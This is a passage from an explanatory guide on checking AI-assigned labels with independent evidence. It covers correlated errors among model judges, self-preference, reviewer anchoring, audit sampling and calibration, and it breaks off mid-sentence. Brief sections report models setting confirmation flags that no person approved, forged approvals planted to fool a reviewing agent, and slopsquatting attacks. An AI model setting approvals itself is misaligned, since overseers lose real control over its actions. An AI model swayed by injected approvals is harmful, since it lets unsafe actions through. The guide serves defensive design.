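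Deciding whether the article supports the label is harder. Article 212 might explain that PDFs come out blank when a printer runs out of memory. The article is real and the quotation is accurate, but it has nothing to do with this customer. Code can test the connection when the claim has a fixed form. For example, if the article applies only to version 6.2 of the software, code can look up the customer's version. Otherwise a person or a second model has to compare the passage with the claim, and a second model may repeat the first one's misreading.

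A log showing that the model opened article 212 before answering doesn't prove that the article supports the label. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes what influenced a conclusion from what supports it, using the example of a false item in an agent's memory that causes an action but supports nothing. The survey marks a link as a "candidate" when content passed from a source into a claim but no support is on record. The tracker could likewise record article 212 only as something the model read, until a reader confirms that it supports the label.

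The help article used to check a label must also be independent of that label. If customers can edit the help pages, an outsider can add the supporting text before sending the report. If the company generates help articles from the tracker's past labels, the article may just repeat the model's earlier guess.

### Looking up an approval in the approver's own record

A comment on a report reads "approved by Dana, security lead", and the model fills in Dana as the approver. The gate should ignore the comment and query the system where security leads record their decisions, looking for an entry made from Dana's own account. The entry must name the same action and the same version of the code, and Dana must not have withdrawn it. If the gate finds no such entry, it treats the action as unapproved.

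The gate then has to check separately whether Dana may approve this kind of action, because a genuine signature doesn't show that. In the experiment by Safin and colleagues, each signed token applies to one task and works only once. This should stop someone from reusing last month's approval for a new action, though the researchers did not test this directly.

Deleting suspicious approvals from the text is a poor substitute for a lookup. Safin and colleagues used a filter to keep legitimate tasks from being blocked. It removed the forged approval in 97.2% of attacked runs, but the reviewing agent then approved 4.2% of the unsafe tasks, up from none without the filter. The obvious forgery had apparently made the agent more cautious about every task. The separate policy check still stopped the unsafe actions that the agent approved.

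Looking up an approval doesn't verify it if the model can write to the record being checked. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, models set confirmation flags that no person had approved, and an agent's memory can also contain an approval that nobody gave. The approvals system should accept entries only from the approvers' accounts, which the model should not be able to access. Even then, a genuine entry doesn't show that Dana read the action carefully before approving it.

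### Why existence is weak evidence

Several of these checks start with a lookup to see whether something exists. A failed lookup is strong evidence against a label, but a successful one may be very weak evidence for it, as in the software package example.

A package is a bundle of reusable code that programmers download by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. An attacker can find out which names a model tends to invent and publish harmful code under one of them. A programmer who follows the model's advice then installs that code. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation named this attack "slopsquatting", as *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) records.

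Slopsquatting adapts an older attack, typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package and waits for somebody to mistype the name. In slopsquatting, the model supplies the wrong name, so even a careful typist is at risk. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reran an earlier study's prompts on newer models and found that the danger remained.

*Names Can Hurt* (2026) explains what a registry lookup can and can't catch. If the registry has no package with the name a model recommended, then certainly nobody can install it. But once an attacker registers that name, the lookup succeeds, so the same check can wrongly accept a name it correctly rejected days earlier. Asking the model to check its own recommendation takes little effort and sometimes helps, but the model can repeat the invented name.

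The strength of an existence check depends on who can create the item being checked. Outsiders can't add a team to the invented company's staff directory, so finding "Documents" there at least proves that the team is real. But outsiders can create customer accounts, public packages and web pages, so for those the gate needs evidence that they can't easily produce, such as a package's presence on a list that the company approved before the model mentioned it. Some tools instead score a package by its number of maintainers, its downloads and its resemblance to known names. This is better than checking only that the package exists, although an attacker can manipulate some of those measures too.

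### What calculation caught and model judges missed

Mathematics allows an unusually clean comparison between independent evidence and a model's opinion. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Somebody must first translate the theorem from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, and language models increasingly do this. Lean can then verify the proof, but it can't check whether the translated statement means the same as the original. Most projects use another model to judge that.

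Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, added two other checks. A numerical check picks values for the variables and calculates whether the statement holds. A vacuity check looks for theorems that are true only because they are empty. The combination still includes model judges. They compared it with several alternatives, including a single judgment by GPT-5.5.

| Set of statements | Wrong among accepted, combined checks | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 | Correct ones flagged, combined checks | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 |
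|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Graduate problems | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| Undergraduate problems | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combination let through fewer errors on every set, but it also flagged many more statements labeled correct in the datasets, so some of the improvement comes from being stricter. The flags from the numerical check alone are more persuasive. Among the graduate problems, it flagged 41 statements labeled correct, and experts found a real defect in all of them.

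One of them concerned a function *f* that is smooth on and around the unit disk, with *f*(0) ≠ 0. The statement claims that a single constant *C* limits a certain error to at most *C*|*z*|^(*m*+1) for every *m* and every *z* in the disk. The numerical check tried *f*(*z*) = e^*z* with *m* = 1. The error is then |1 − (1 + *z*)| = |*z*|, so the claim requires

|*z*| ≤ *C*|*z*|², or *C* ≥ 1 ÷ |*z*|.

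As *z* approaches 0, the right-hand side grows without bound, so no constant works. Every model judge in the comparison had accepted the statement. The translation was in fact faithful to an original that was false.

Similarly, a second model that checked the label "export" against the blank PDF complaint would probably have accepted the label, because the evidence against it was in the permissions record.

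In another case, the original theorem listed points in order of their distance from zero, while the Lean version listed them in order of one coordinate. That order contradicts the theorem's other assumptions, and anything can be proved from contradictory assumptions, so Lean accepted a proof. Every model judge again approved the statement. The vacuity check replaced the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder, and Lean still accepted the proof.

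The judges could detect this kind of defect in some cases. Mei and Douglas also planted impossible assumptions in 20 statements, and GPT-5.5 flagged all 20. The vacuity check flagged none, probably because its test for contradictions needs a finished proof. The two methods miss different defects, which is a good reason to use both.

The comparison on special functions is biased toward the new method because it includes 100 past errors from the project's own log, 76 of which the numerical or vacuity check had originally found. The numerical check isn't purely mechanical, since running it involved calls to a language model. It cost about 20 cents per statement, compared with 4 cents for GPT-5.5's judgment. It also works only when there is something to calculate. On a set of 621 research-level statements, it flagged only 12, and four of those were false alarms caused by errors in connecting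 it to the projects' definitions.

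## Getting a second opinion from another model or a person

A second model that reads only the blank PDF complaint would probably accept "export" too. Its agreement is less useful the more likely it was to make the same mistake as the first model.

The effect is easiest to calculate with only two permitted labels, because two wrong answers then always match. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of 10,000 reports.

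| | Mistakes are independent | Second model repeats 60% of the first one's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,600 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 600 |
| Models disagree | 1,800 | 800 |
| Share of agreed labels that are wrong | 1.2% | 6.5% |

If *e* is each model's error rate and *c* is the share of the first model's mistakes that the second repeats, the share of agreed labels that are wrong is

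*e* × *c* ÷ (1 − 2*e* + 2*e* × *c*).

If the two models' mistakes are independent, *c* equals *e* and the models agree on 82% of reports. If *c* is 60%, they agree on 92%, but the agreed labels are not much better than the first model's labels alone, which are wrong 10% of the time. A team that picked its second model by how often it agreed with the first would therefore pick the worse reviewer.

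### How often models share mistakes

Researchers usually report an error correlation, ρ, which is 0 when two models' mistakes are independent and 1 when both are always wrong on the same items. For two models with the same error rate,

*c* = *e* + ρ × (1 − *e*),

so the 60% case above has a correlation of 0.56. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the same average correlation among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The three models judged which of two responses was better on 400 pairs with reference answers, and each was right 91% to 93% of the time. Using different companies' models didn't help much. Across all six leading models in the study, the correlation averaged 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models.

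A common way to express the loss is the effective number of judges,

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ),

where *n* is the number of models and ρ their average correlation. The three leading models are worth about 1.4 independent judges by this measure, and ten judges built from five small open models are worth about 3.5. The number describes how much independent information the votes contain and can't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. On those 400 pairs, the three leading models' majority was right 93.3% of the time, slightly above their average of 92%. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where they averaged 71%, their majority was right only 68% of the time.

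Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges and scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member. On the other two sets, the best member beat the panel. All nine models agreed on 319 of the main items and were wrong on 9% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. However, Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable minority readings.

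When there are more than two labels, two models can make different mistakes on the same item, and their disagreement then shows that something is wrong. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistake, using 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. If the tracker's two models also matched on 60% of their joint mistakes, the share of agreed labels that are wrong would fall from 6.5% to 4.0%.

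A second model can offer weak protection because models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

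Two dissimilar models can give the same wrong answer because some wrong answers look plausible. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the agreement between two models with how strongly each wrong option attracts other models. If a complaint's wording wrongly suggests the label "export", switching to another company's model probably won't help.

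Mistakes in the reference answers can also make models look more alike than they are, because every model that answers one of those items correctly is marked wrong. When Hossain and colleagues randomly changed up to 10% of the reference answers, the correlation among the small open models barely moved. The problem is probably larger for models that disagree with the reference on only 8% of items, because a few bad references would account for a large share of their apparent mistakes.

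### Preference for a model's own output

A second opinion can also be biased toward the first. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of closely related models, more favourably than it deserves. Measuring this bias requires tasks with known answers, because a good model may prefer its own output when that output is actually better.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 open models compare their own answers with those of seven other models in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. The strongest models preferred their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen still preferred its own answer 86% of the time. A company most needs a reviewer in such cases. Having the judging model write out longer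 reasoning before its verdict reduced the bias.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, replaced comparisons with individual requirements that code could check, such as whether a program passes a test. They measured how often a judge passed output that had failed a requirement, then divided the rate for the judge's own output by the rate for output from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

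| Judge | Share of verdicts that were right, programming | Self-preference ratio, programming | Self-preference ratio, simple instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 | 1.1 |

GPT-5 had the largest ratio in programming, 20, but was also the most accurate judge, so the ratio does not make it a bad reviewer overall. The ratio may partly reflect repeated mistakes rather than favouritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing a program is likely to misunderstand it again when checking the program. On the simple instructions, most ratios were close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference there but did not remove it.

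Related models also favour each other. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, collected 9,312 judgments from four open model families, with no model judging its own text. They compared how different judges rated the same family, and found that each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. This method avoids the common error of comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families, which makes any judge from a strong family look biased.

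The order of the answers had a larger effect. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges changed their choice in 55.4% of cases. Judges choosing at random would do so 50% of the time, so many of these judgments must have depended on the answers' position instead of their content. A team that asks a model to compare two labels should run the comparison in both orders and treat a changed choice as no opinion.

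A simpler approach is to have the second model propose its own label from the report, without seeing the first model's label or explanation, and have code compare the two labels. The second model then has no earlier answer to favour, although it can still make the same mistake as the first.

### When a second model still helps

In the blank PDF example, a second model that reads the permissions record could catch a mistake that the complaint makes likely. The tracker could also ask the second model to list any facts that contradict "export", instead of asking whether the label is right, and then look those facts up. The model might miss something, but its agreement alone wouldn't be enough to confirm the label.

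If both models must do the same task from the same evidence, people can still use their disagreements to decide where to look. Choosing the second model involves a trade-off between accuracy and low correlation with the first. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.07 between leading models and small open ones, but the small models were right only about 66% of the time. The table below applies these figures to 10,000 reports with two permitted labels and a first model that is wrong on 800 of them.

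| Second model | Reports on which the models disagree | First model's mistakes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (8% wrong, correlation 0.56) | about 650 | about 320 |
| Small open model (34% wrong, correlation 0.07) | about 3,480 | about 440 |

The small model exposes more of the first model's mistakes, but people have to read over five times as many reports. Half of the first model's disagreements with the leading model reveal a mistake, compared with one in eight of its disagreements with the small model. The small model is worth using only if reviewers have time for the extra reports or a missed mistake would have very serious consequences.

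The same idea can find mistakes in stored labels. Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*, flag a label as suspect when two models both disagree with it. They note that this works better when the models are more independent. If both models make the same mistake, the method flags a correct label, so a person should check each flagged label before anyone replaces it.

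### What a displayed suggestion does to a reviewer

People's mistakes appear to overlap less than models' do. Kohli's effective number for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8, depending on the dataset, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But showing people a model's suggestion can make their judgments less independent, because people tend to stay close to the first answer they see (anchoring) and to rely too heavily on a machine's advice (automation bias).

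Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this with 410 online workers. In the main experiment, the workers read 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines and chose from 20 themes. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some groups worked without help, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions shown |
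|---|---|---|
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| GPT-4's themes that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's themes that all five people chose | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The suggestions did not save time, although the assisted workers' extra seconds may have come from rating the suggestions. Those workers also felt more confident. The last row shows that five reviewers who see the same suggestion no longer give five independent opinions. The suggestions also changed the overall findings. Workers applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts without help and to 19 with suggestions written beside the text.

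Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to score GPT-4. Its F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions, even though its answers were the same. The experiment can't show which labels were better, because the themes are open to interpretation and the workers were not experts. But it does show that a company will overestimate its model if it tests the model against labels that people chose after seeing its suggestions.

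Reviewers may also accept more wrong labels when rejecting one takes extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct every figure they marked as wrong were more likely to accept incorrect figures. People who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors, while a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. To keep rejection easy, the tracker should let a reviewer reject "export" with one click and leave choosing a replacement to someone else.

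Suggestions can also reduce the time and cost of labelling, according to earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *DALL* that their labelling system was at least as accurate as a tool for labelling by hand, a tool for writing labelling rules, and GPT-3.5 Turbo working alone, and took substantially less time. People using the system write rules with a model's help and review uncertain items picked out by software, so the saving can't be credited to the suggestions alone. But it suggests that a model's help is more useful when people also control the rules.

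Beck and colleagues warn that many favourable studies measured quality by how often annotators agreed. Given Schroeder's result, agreement is weak evidence of quality, because annotators who see the same suggestion agree more often whether or not it is right. To find out whether suggestions help, a team can have people label a random sample without them, then compare the labels made with and without suggestions against independent evidence.

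### Facial recognition and the photo line-up

Police facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database and returns the most similar faces. The result is an attribution because it suggests who committed a crime. Under common police rules, it is an investigative lead that officers must corroborate before making an arrest.

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Michigan State Police had run a blurry still from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photo of Williams. The report stated in capital letters that the match was not a positive identification. A detective then put the photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop. She picked Williams, but she had not seen the theft, only the same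 video.

A line-up built around a software match does little to corroborate the match, even with a real eyewitness, because the witness and the software are both responding to the same resemblance. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 80% of the time and an innocent suspect whom police found by other means 10% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by 80 ÷ 10 = 8. But when the software chose the suspect because he resembles the person in the video, a witness might pick him 70% of the time even if he is innocent. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only 80 ÷ 70, or about 1.1.

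A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 counted eight people whom American police had wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition match, three of them in Detroit. Porcha Woodruff, one of the three, was eight months pregnant when police arrested her in 2023 for a carjacking, after the victim picked her photo from a line-up. The newspaper also examined 23 police departments that kept detailed records, and found that 15 had arrested people without independent evidence to support a match.

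More cases have come to light since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert Williams) on suspicion of exposing himself to a woman. She had picked him from a line-up that followed a match, although he was about eight inches taller than the man she had described. His phone's location data put him miles away, and prosecutors dropped the case. In March 2026, news organizations reported that Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, had spent more than five months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota. Bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time.

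These cases can't provide an error rate, because police departments publish too little about how many searches they run and how many lead to arrests. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher than the known one, since a defendant may never learn that software suggested his name.

Robert Williams sued, and Detroit settled in June 2024. The settlement bars police from arresting someone based only on a facial recognition match, or on a match and a line-up that directly follows it. Officers need independent, reliable evidence connecting the person to the crime before they can hold a line-up. Detroit also agreed to train its officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

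The rule on line-ups is the most useful part for anyone designing a review process. The Williams report carried a warning that the match was only a lead, but the line-up gave the detective a second result that looked like confirmation. Detroit now has to obtain independent evidence before asking for an opinion that the match could have influenced.

### Three ways to use a human reviewer

In blind review, the reviewer labels the item before seeing the model's suggestion. A company can instead show the reviewer the suggestion from the start, or send people only the items on which two models disagree. The comparison below uses invented figures for the tracker and assumes its model mislabels 1,000 of 10,000 reports.

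A blind review, in which the reviewer doesn't see the model's suggested label, takes one minute, and the reviewer repeats 10% of the model's mistakes. Showing the suggestion cuts the time to half a minute, but the reviewer then accepts 40% of the wrong labels. In the last row, the second model repeats 60% of the first model's mistakes, and a person does a blind review of the cases where the two models disagree.

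| Method | Reports a person reads | Time | Wrong labels left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind review of everything | 10,000 | 167 hours | 100 |
| Review with the suggestion shown | 10,000 | 83 hours | 400 |
| Blind review of disagreements only | 800 | 13 hours | 640 |

Reviewing only disagreements finds about 27 wrong labels per hour, compared with about five for blind review of everything. But it leaves the most mistakes, 640, of which 600 are on reports that nobody reads because both models gave the same wrong label. When reviewers can see the model's suggested label, the mistakes they miss are mostly wrong labels that sound plausible. Blind review misses mistakes on reports that mislead both people and models, such as the blank PDF complaint when the reviewer can't see the permissions record.

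The time saved by showing the suggestion is the least certain figure in the table. If seeing the suggestion doesn't make reviewers faster, as in Schroeder's experiment, blind review takes the same time and leaves fewer mistakes. But with blind review, somebody also has to settle each case where the reviewer and the model differ, including those where the reviewer was wrong.

For most labels, the company could review disagreements and add a blind review of a random sample of the labels on which the models agree. Without that sample, it couldn't detect the 600 mistakes the models share. Blind review of every report is justified when the label would end scrutiny or trigger a serious action and no independent evidence is available. Hiding the category field does little to make the review blind if the report arrives in a queue called "Possible export faults".

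### Correcting FOLIO and MALLS

FOLIO and MALLS are datasets that pair English sentences with formulas in first-order logic, a formal language that lets software check reasoning. Researchers use them to test how well models translate English into logic. GPT-4 generated the formulas in MALLS, and the dataset's creators described 1,000 entries as checked by people.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) examined 275 entries from FOLIO and the first 100 of the checked entries from MALLS. They found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. Two reviewers with training in logic each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half, without seeing the answers of the models they would later test. In 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries, they disagreed about whether the original formula was correct, and they settled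 these cases by discussion.

After the corrections, three models' measured accuracy rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, because the models had often been right where the dataset was wrong. The 42% error rate in MALLS also shows that a model's labels can contain many errors even when the dataset's creators call them "human-checked", though Brunello and colleagues did not investigate how the original checkers worked.

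They then tested whether a model could guide this kind of correction. The model reads each sentence and its formula, then answers "yes" if the formula is right, "no" if it is wrong, or "?" if it is unsure or the sentence is ambiguous. A person reviews the malformed answers first, then those marked "?", then "no", and finally "yes". With Gemma 4, the best of the three models, FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after a person reviewed about 20% of the entries, and MALLS after about 5%. Reaching it by reviewing the original entries in random order would have required checking 76% of them.

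These figures overstate what the review order achieves. Accuracy on MALLS started at 58% and rose by 32 percentage points, but correcting 5% of the entries can add at most 5 points. At least 27 points therefore came from the model, which also rewrites any formula it does not mark "yes", and no person had checked those rewrites at that stage. Brunello and colleagues also simulated a reviewer in this test who corrects every mistake immediately, which real reviewers don't.

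The entries marked "yes" made up about half of each dataset, and over 97% of them were right. If a careful person reviewed only the other half, about 1.5% of all entries would still be wrong. This would halve the reviewer's work without relying on any unchecked rewriting.

The method depends on the model rarely marking a correct formula as wrong. Gemma 4 made this mistake on only about 3% of the correct entries in FOLIO. Brunello and colleagues advise checking this error rate on a small sample before using the method with another model or dataset. The invented company could check it on a few hundred reports that its engineers have already resolved, including some like the blank PDF report, where the wrong label is easy to choose.

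## Measuring the error rate and deciding which labels to accept automatically

The company can't use the tracker's correction log to measure how often its labels are wrong, because most corrections come from the one team that easily recognises misrouted reports. Instead, it needs an audit sample, a set of reports that people label again so that code can compare their labels with the committed ones.

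The reports should be selected with a random number generator, since engineers would tend to pick memorable ones. The auditors should label them blind, and they need access to the logs and permission records, or they will repeat the model's mistake on reports like the one about blank PDFs. Each queue needs its own sample. A random 300 of the month's 10,000 reports would contain only about eight of the 278 in the security queue, too few to estimate that queue's error rate. Sampling matters most for reports that the tracker closed as harmless, because nobody else will read them.

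### What a clean audit rules out

Of the 9,722 reports that the invented model labels "not security", 20 do concern security. If an engineer audits a random 300 of them, the chance that she finds no mistake is

(1 − 20 ÷ 9,722)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.54.

(The exact figure is 53%, because she won't draw the same report twice.) So the audit will probably find no errors, even though the model missed one in ten of the month's security reports.

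To see what a clean audit does rule out, she can look for the error rate *p* at which 300 reports would still come back clean 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%.

Applied to 9,722 reports, that rate lets her claim with 95% confidence that at most about 97 labels are wrong, which is nearly five times the true number. At the $5,000 per missed report assumed earlier, the audit does not rule out a loss of up to $485,000 a month. For any audit of *n* items that finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

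She would have to read roughly 1,400 reports to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 20 mistakes. She can read fewer if she concentrates on the kinds of reports where mistakes are more common. Suppose 600 of the 9,722 reports mention passwords, shared links or other people's files, and 15 of the 20 mistakes are among them. If she reads 200 of those 600 and 100 of the remaining 9,122, she has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one mistake and will find about five on average.

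Dividing five by 300 would give an error rate of 1.7%, eight times the true rate, so she has to weight the results. Each report she read from the suspicious group represents 3 reports, and each from the rest represents about 91, so the five mistakes she found in the suspicious group give an estimate of 15. This estimate misses the five mistakes in the rest, and finding no mistakes in a sample of 100 from that group can only rule out a total above about 270 there. Sampling the suspicious group more heavily is a good way to learn how the model fails, but a tight upper limit on the total number of mistakes still requires a large random sample.

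### Why a model's confidence is not an error rate

Estimating the error rate from the model's confidence would take much less work, but the estimate is reliable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels to which a calibrated model gives a confidence of 0.9 are correct.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, which Hao and colleagues also use. Code sorts the labels into groups by confidence and calculates

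ECE = Σ *wᵢ* × |*cᵢ* − *aᵢ*|,

where *wᵢ* is group *i*'s share of all labels, *cᵢ* its average confidence and *aᵢ* the share of its labels that are right. The table shows invented figures for the tracker's categories, 95% of which are right.

| Confidence | Labels | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 7,000 | 98% | 1 point |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 92% | 2 points |
| 0.70 | 1,000 | 80% | 10 points |

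The calibration error is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.021. This is low, but it is an average over all groups, so it is a poor guide to the group that the company most wants to accept automatically. The 7,000 labels in that group contain 140 mistakes, twice as many as a confidence of 0.99 implies.

Software can calculate a confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, or ask the model for a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, explains that asking is a problem because the number is itself generated text, and the model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it.

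Recent measurements of calibration vary widely. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) asked 19 language models to state their confidence while labelling text. Claude Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median calibration errors of 0.066 to 0.075, and the other 16 models all had median errors above 0.157. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested 15 leading models with the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing.

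The best Claude result is good by these standards, but an average gap of nearly seven points is far too wide for a company that needs to distinguish labels with a 1% error rate from those with a 5% error rate.

Training seems to cause part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites findings that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes calibration worse, and that the reward models used in later training often favour confident answers whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside the models it studied, but their stated confidence barely reflected it. Steering the models' internal values brought their stated confidence closer to that information, but a company that rents a commercial model usually can't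 do this.

A pipeline can correct the model's confidence using items with known labels. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen so that the resulting probabilities fit the known labels. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. Hao and colleagues fitted these corrections on half of their data and tested them on the other half. The calibration error fell from 0.262 to 0.030 for an image classifier, and from 0.183 to 0.090 for a small language model answering multiple-choice questions. Neither correction changes which answers a model is more confident about, so neither can help if the model is most confident in its wrong labels.

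The correction matters more when a team combines several models' answers by confidence. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) notes that overconfident models otherwise dominate the result, and cites work in which correcting each model separately before combining them reduced the calibration error by 46%.

### Setting an acceptance threshold

Suppose the company wants to accept every label with a confidence score of at least 0.95, and to claim with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the accepted labels are wrong. The score is useful for selecting labels even if it is uncalibrated, but the company has to audit the accepted labels to support the claim.

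If exactly 1% of them were wrong, the chance of finding at most *k* mistakes among *n* audited labels would be

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × 0.01^*i* × 0.99^(*n*−*i*), summed over *i* from 0 to *k*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* items from *n*. The company can make its claim if that chance is 5% or less. With no mistakes the formula reduces to 0.99^*n* ≤ 0.05, which first holds at *n* = 299.

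| Mistakes allowed | Accepted labels to audit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The company has to choose a row before the audit starts. Suppose the auditors plan for 299 labels, find one mistake, and then read another 174 to try to meet the next row's requirement. With a true error rate of 1%, this procedure passes 7.6% of the time, so the company can no longer claim 95% confidence.

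The test also often rejects good models. If 0.5% of the accepted labels are wrong, half the permitted rate, an audit of 299 labels will find no errors only 22% of the time. A larger audit that allows some errors would pass good models more often, but it requires more reading.

The 1% limit is an example; the real limit should depend on the cost of a mistake. For closing a security review, the earlier cost rule allowed one error in 2,500. To show a rate that low, auditors would have to read about 7,500 closures without finding a mistake. The tracker makes only 9,722 closures a month, so the company might as well check them all. Automatic acceptance based on a sample suits labels whose mistakes cost little enough that an error rate of about 1% is tolerable.

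A lower threshold accepts more labels, so companies will want to try several and keep the lowest that passes the audit. But each additional threshold they try increases the chance that one that lets through too many mistakes will pass by luck. If five thresholds are each slightly over the error limit, and each has a 5% chance of passing an independent audit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

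The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of a false claim by the number of attempts. With five thresholds, each must pass at 1%, which takes 459 labels without a mistake instead of 299. Alternatively, the company can fix the order of the thresholds in advance, from strictest to loosest, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. It then makes a false claim only if it passes the first unacceptable threshold, which happens at most 5% of the time.

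*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this ordered testing to language models that judge text. The method uses human labels on a sample of items to choose a confidence threshold. When a model's confidence is below the threshold, it abstains and passes the item to a stronger model. The user chooses a minimum rate of agreement with people and a probability, and the method guarantees with that probability that the items the models do judge will meet that rate.

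The guarantee covers agreement and not truth, so a mistake that people share with the model counts as a success.

### When the guarantee lapses

All these calculations assume that future reports resemble the audited ones. Suppose the model gets 10% of its accepted labels wrong on reports about a new mobile app and 0.5% wrong on everything else. In January, 2% of accepted labels concern the app, so the overall error rate is 0.02 × 10% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.69%, and the threshold passes the audit. By March the app accounts for 20% of accepted labels, and the error rate is 2.4%. The model's error rate on each kind of report hasn't changed, but the January estimate is now too low because more of the accepted labels concern the app.

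A new product, a revised prompt or an unannounced update to the model can have this effect. Recalibration doesn't protect against it, since Hao and colleagues expect a corrected confidence to stay reliable only on new data of the same kind. The company should therefore keep auditing a small random sample of accepted labels every week, and repeat the full test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

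An attacker can deliberately break the assumption by rewording his report until it passes a threshold that the company set using ordinary customers' reports. The company therefore still needs the protections described earlier, and weekly audits are unlikely to catch him quickly. If he gets ten reports past the model in a month, a random sample of 300 out of 10,000 will miss all ten about 74% of the time.

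### Correcting the totals

Some labels are used only for a chart or a staffing plan, so the company needs an accurate total but doesn't need to know which individual labels are wrong. The invented model flagged 278 of 10,000 reports as security problems, or 2.78%, when the true share was 2%. If the company knows how often the model misses security problems and how often it flags other reports by mistake, it can calculate the true share.

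Sensitivity is another name for recall, here 90%. Specificity is the share of ordinary reports that the model correctly leaves unflagged, here 99%. If *p* is the true share, the flagged share is

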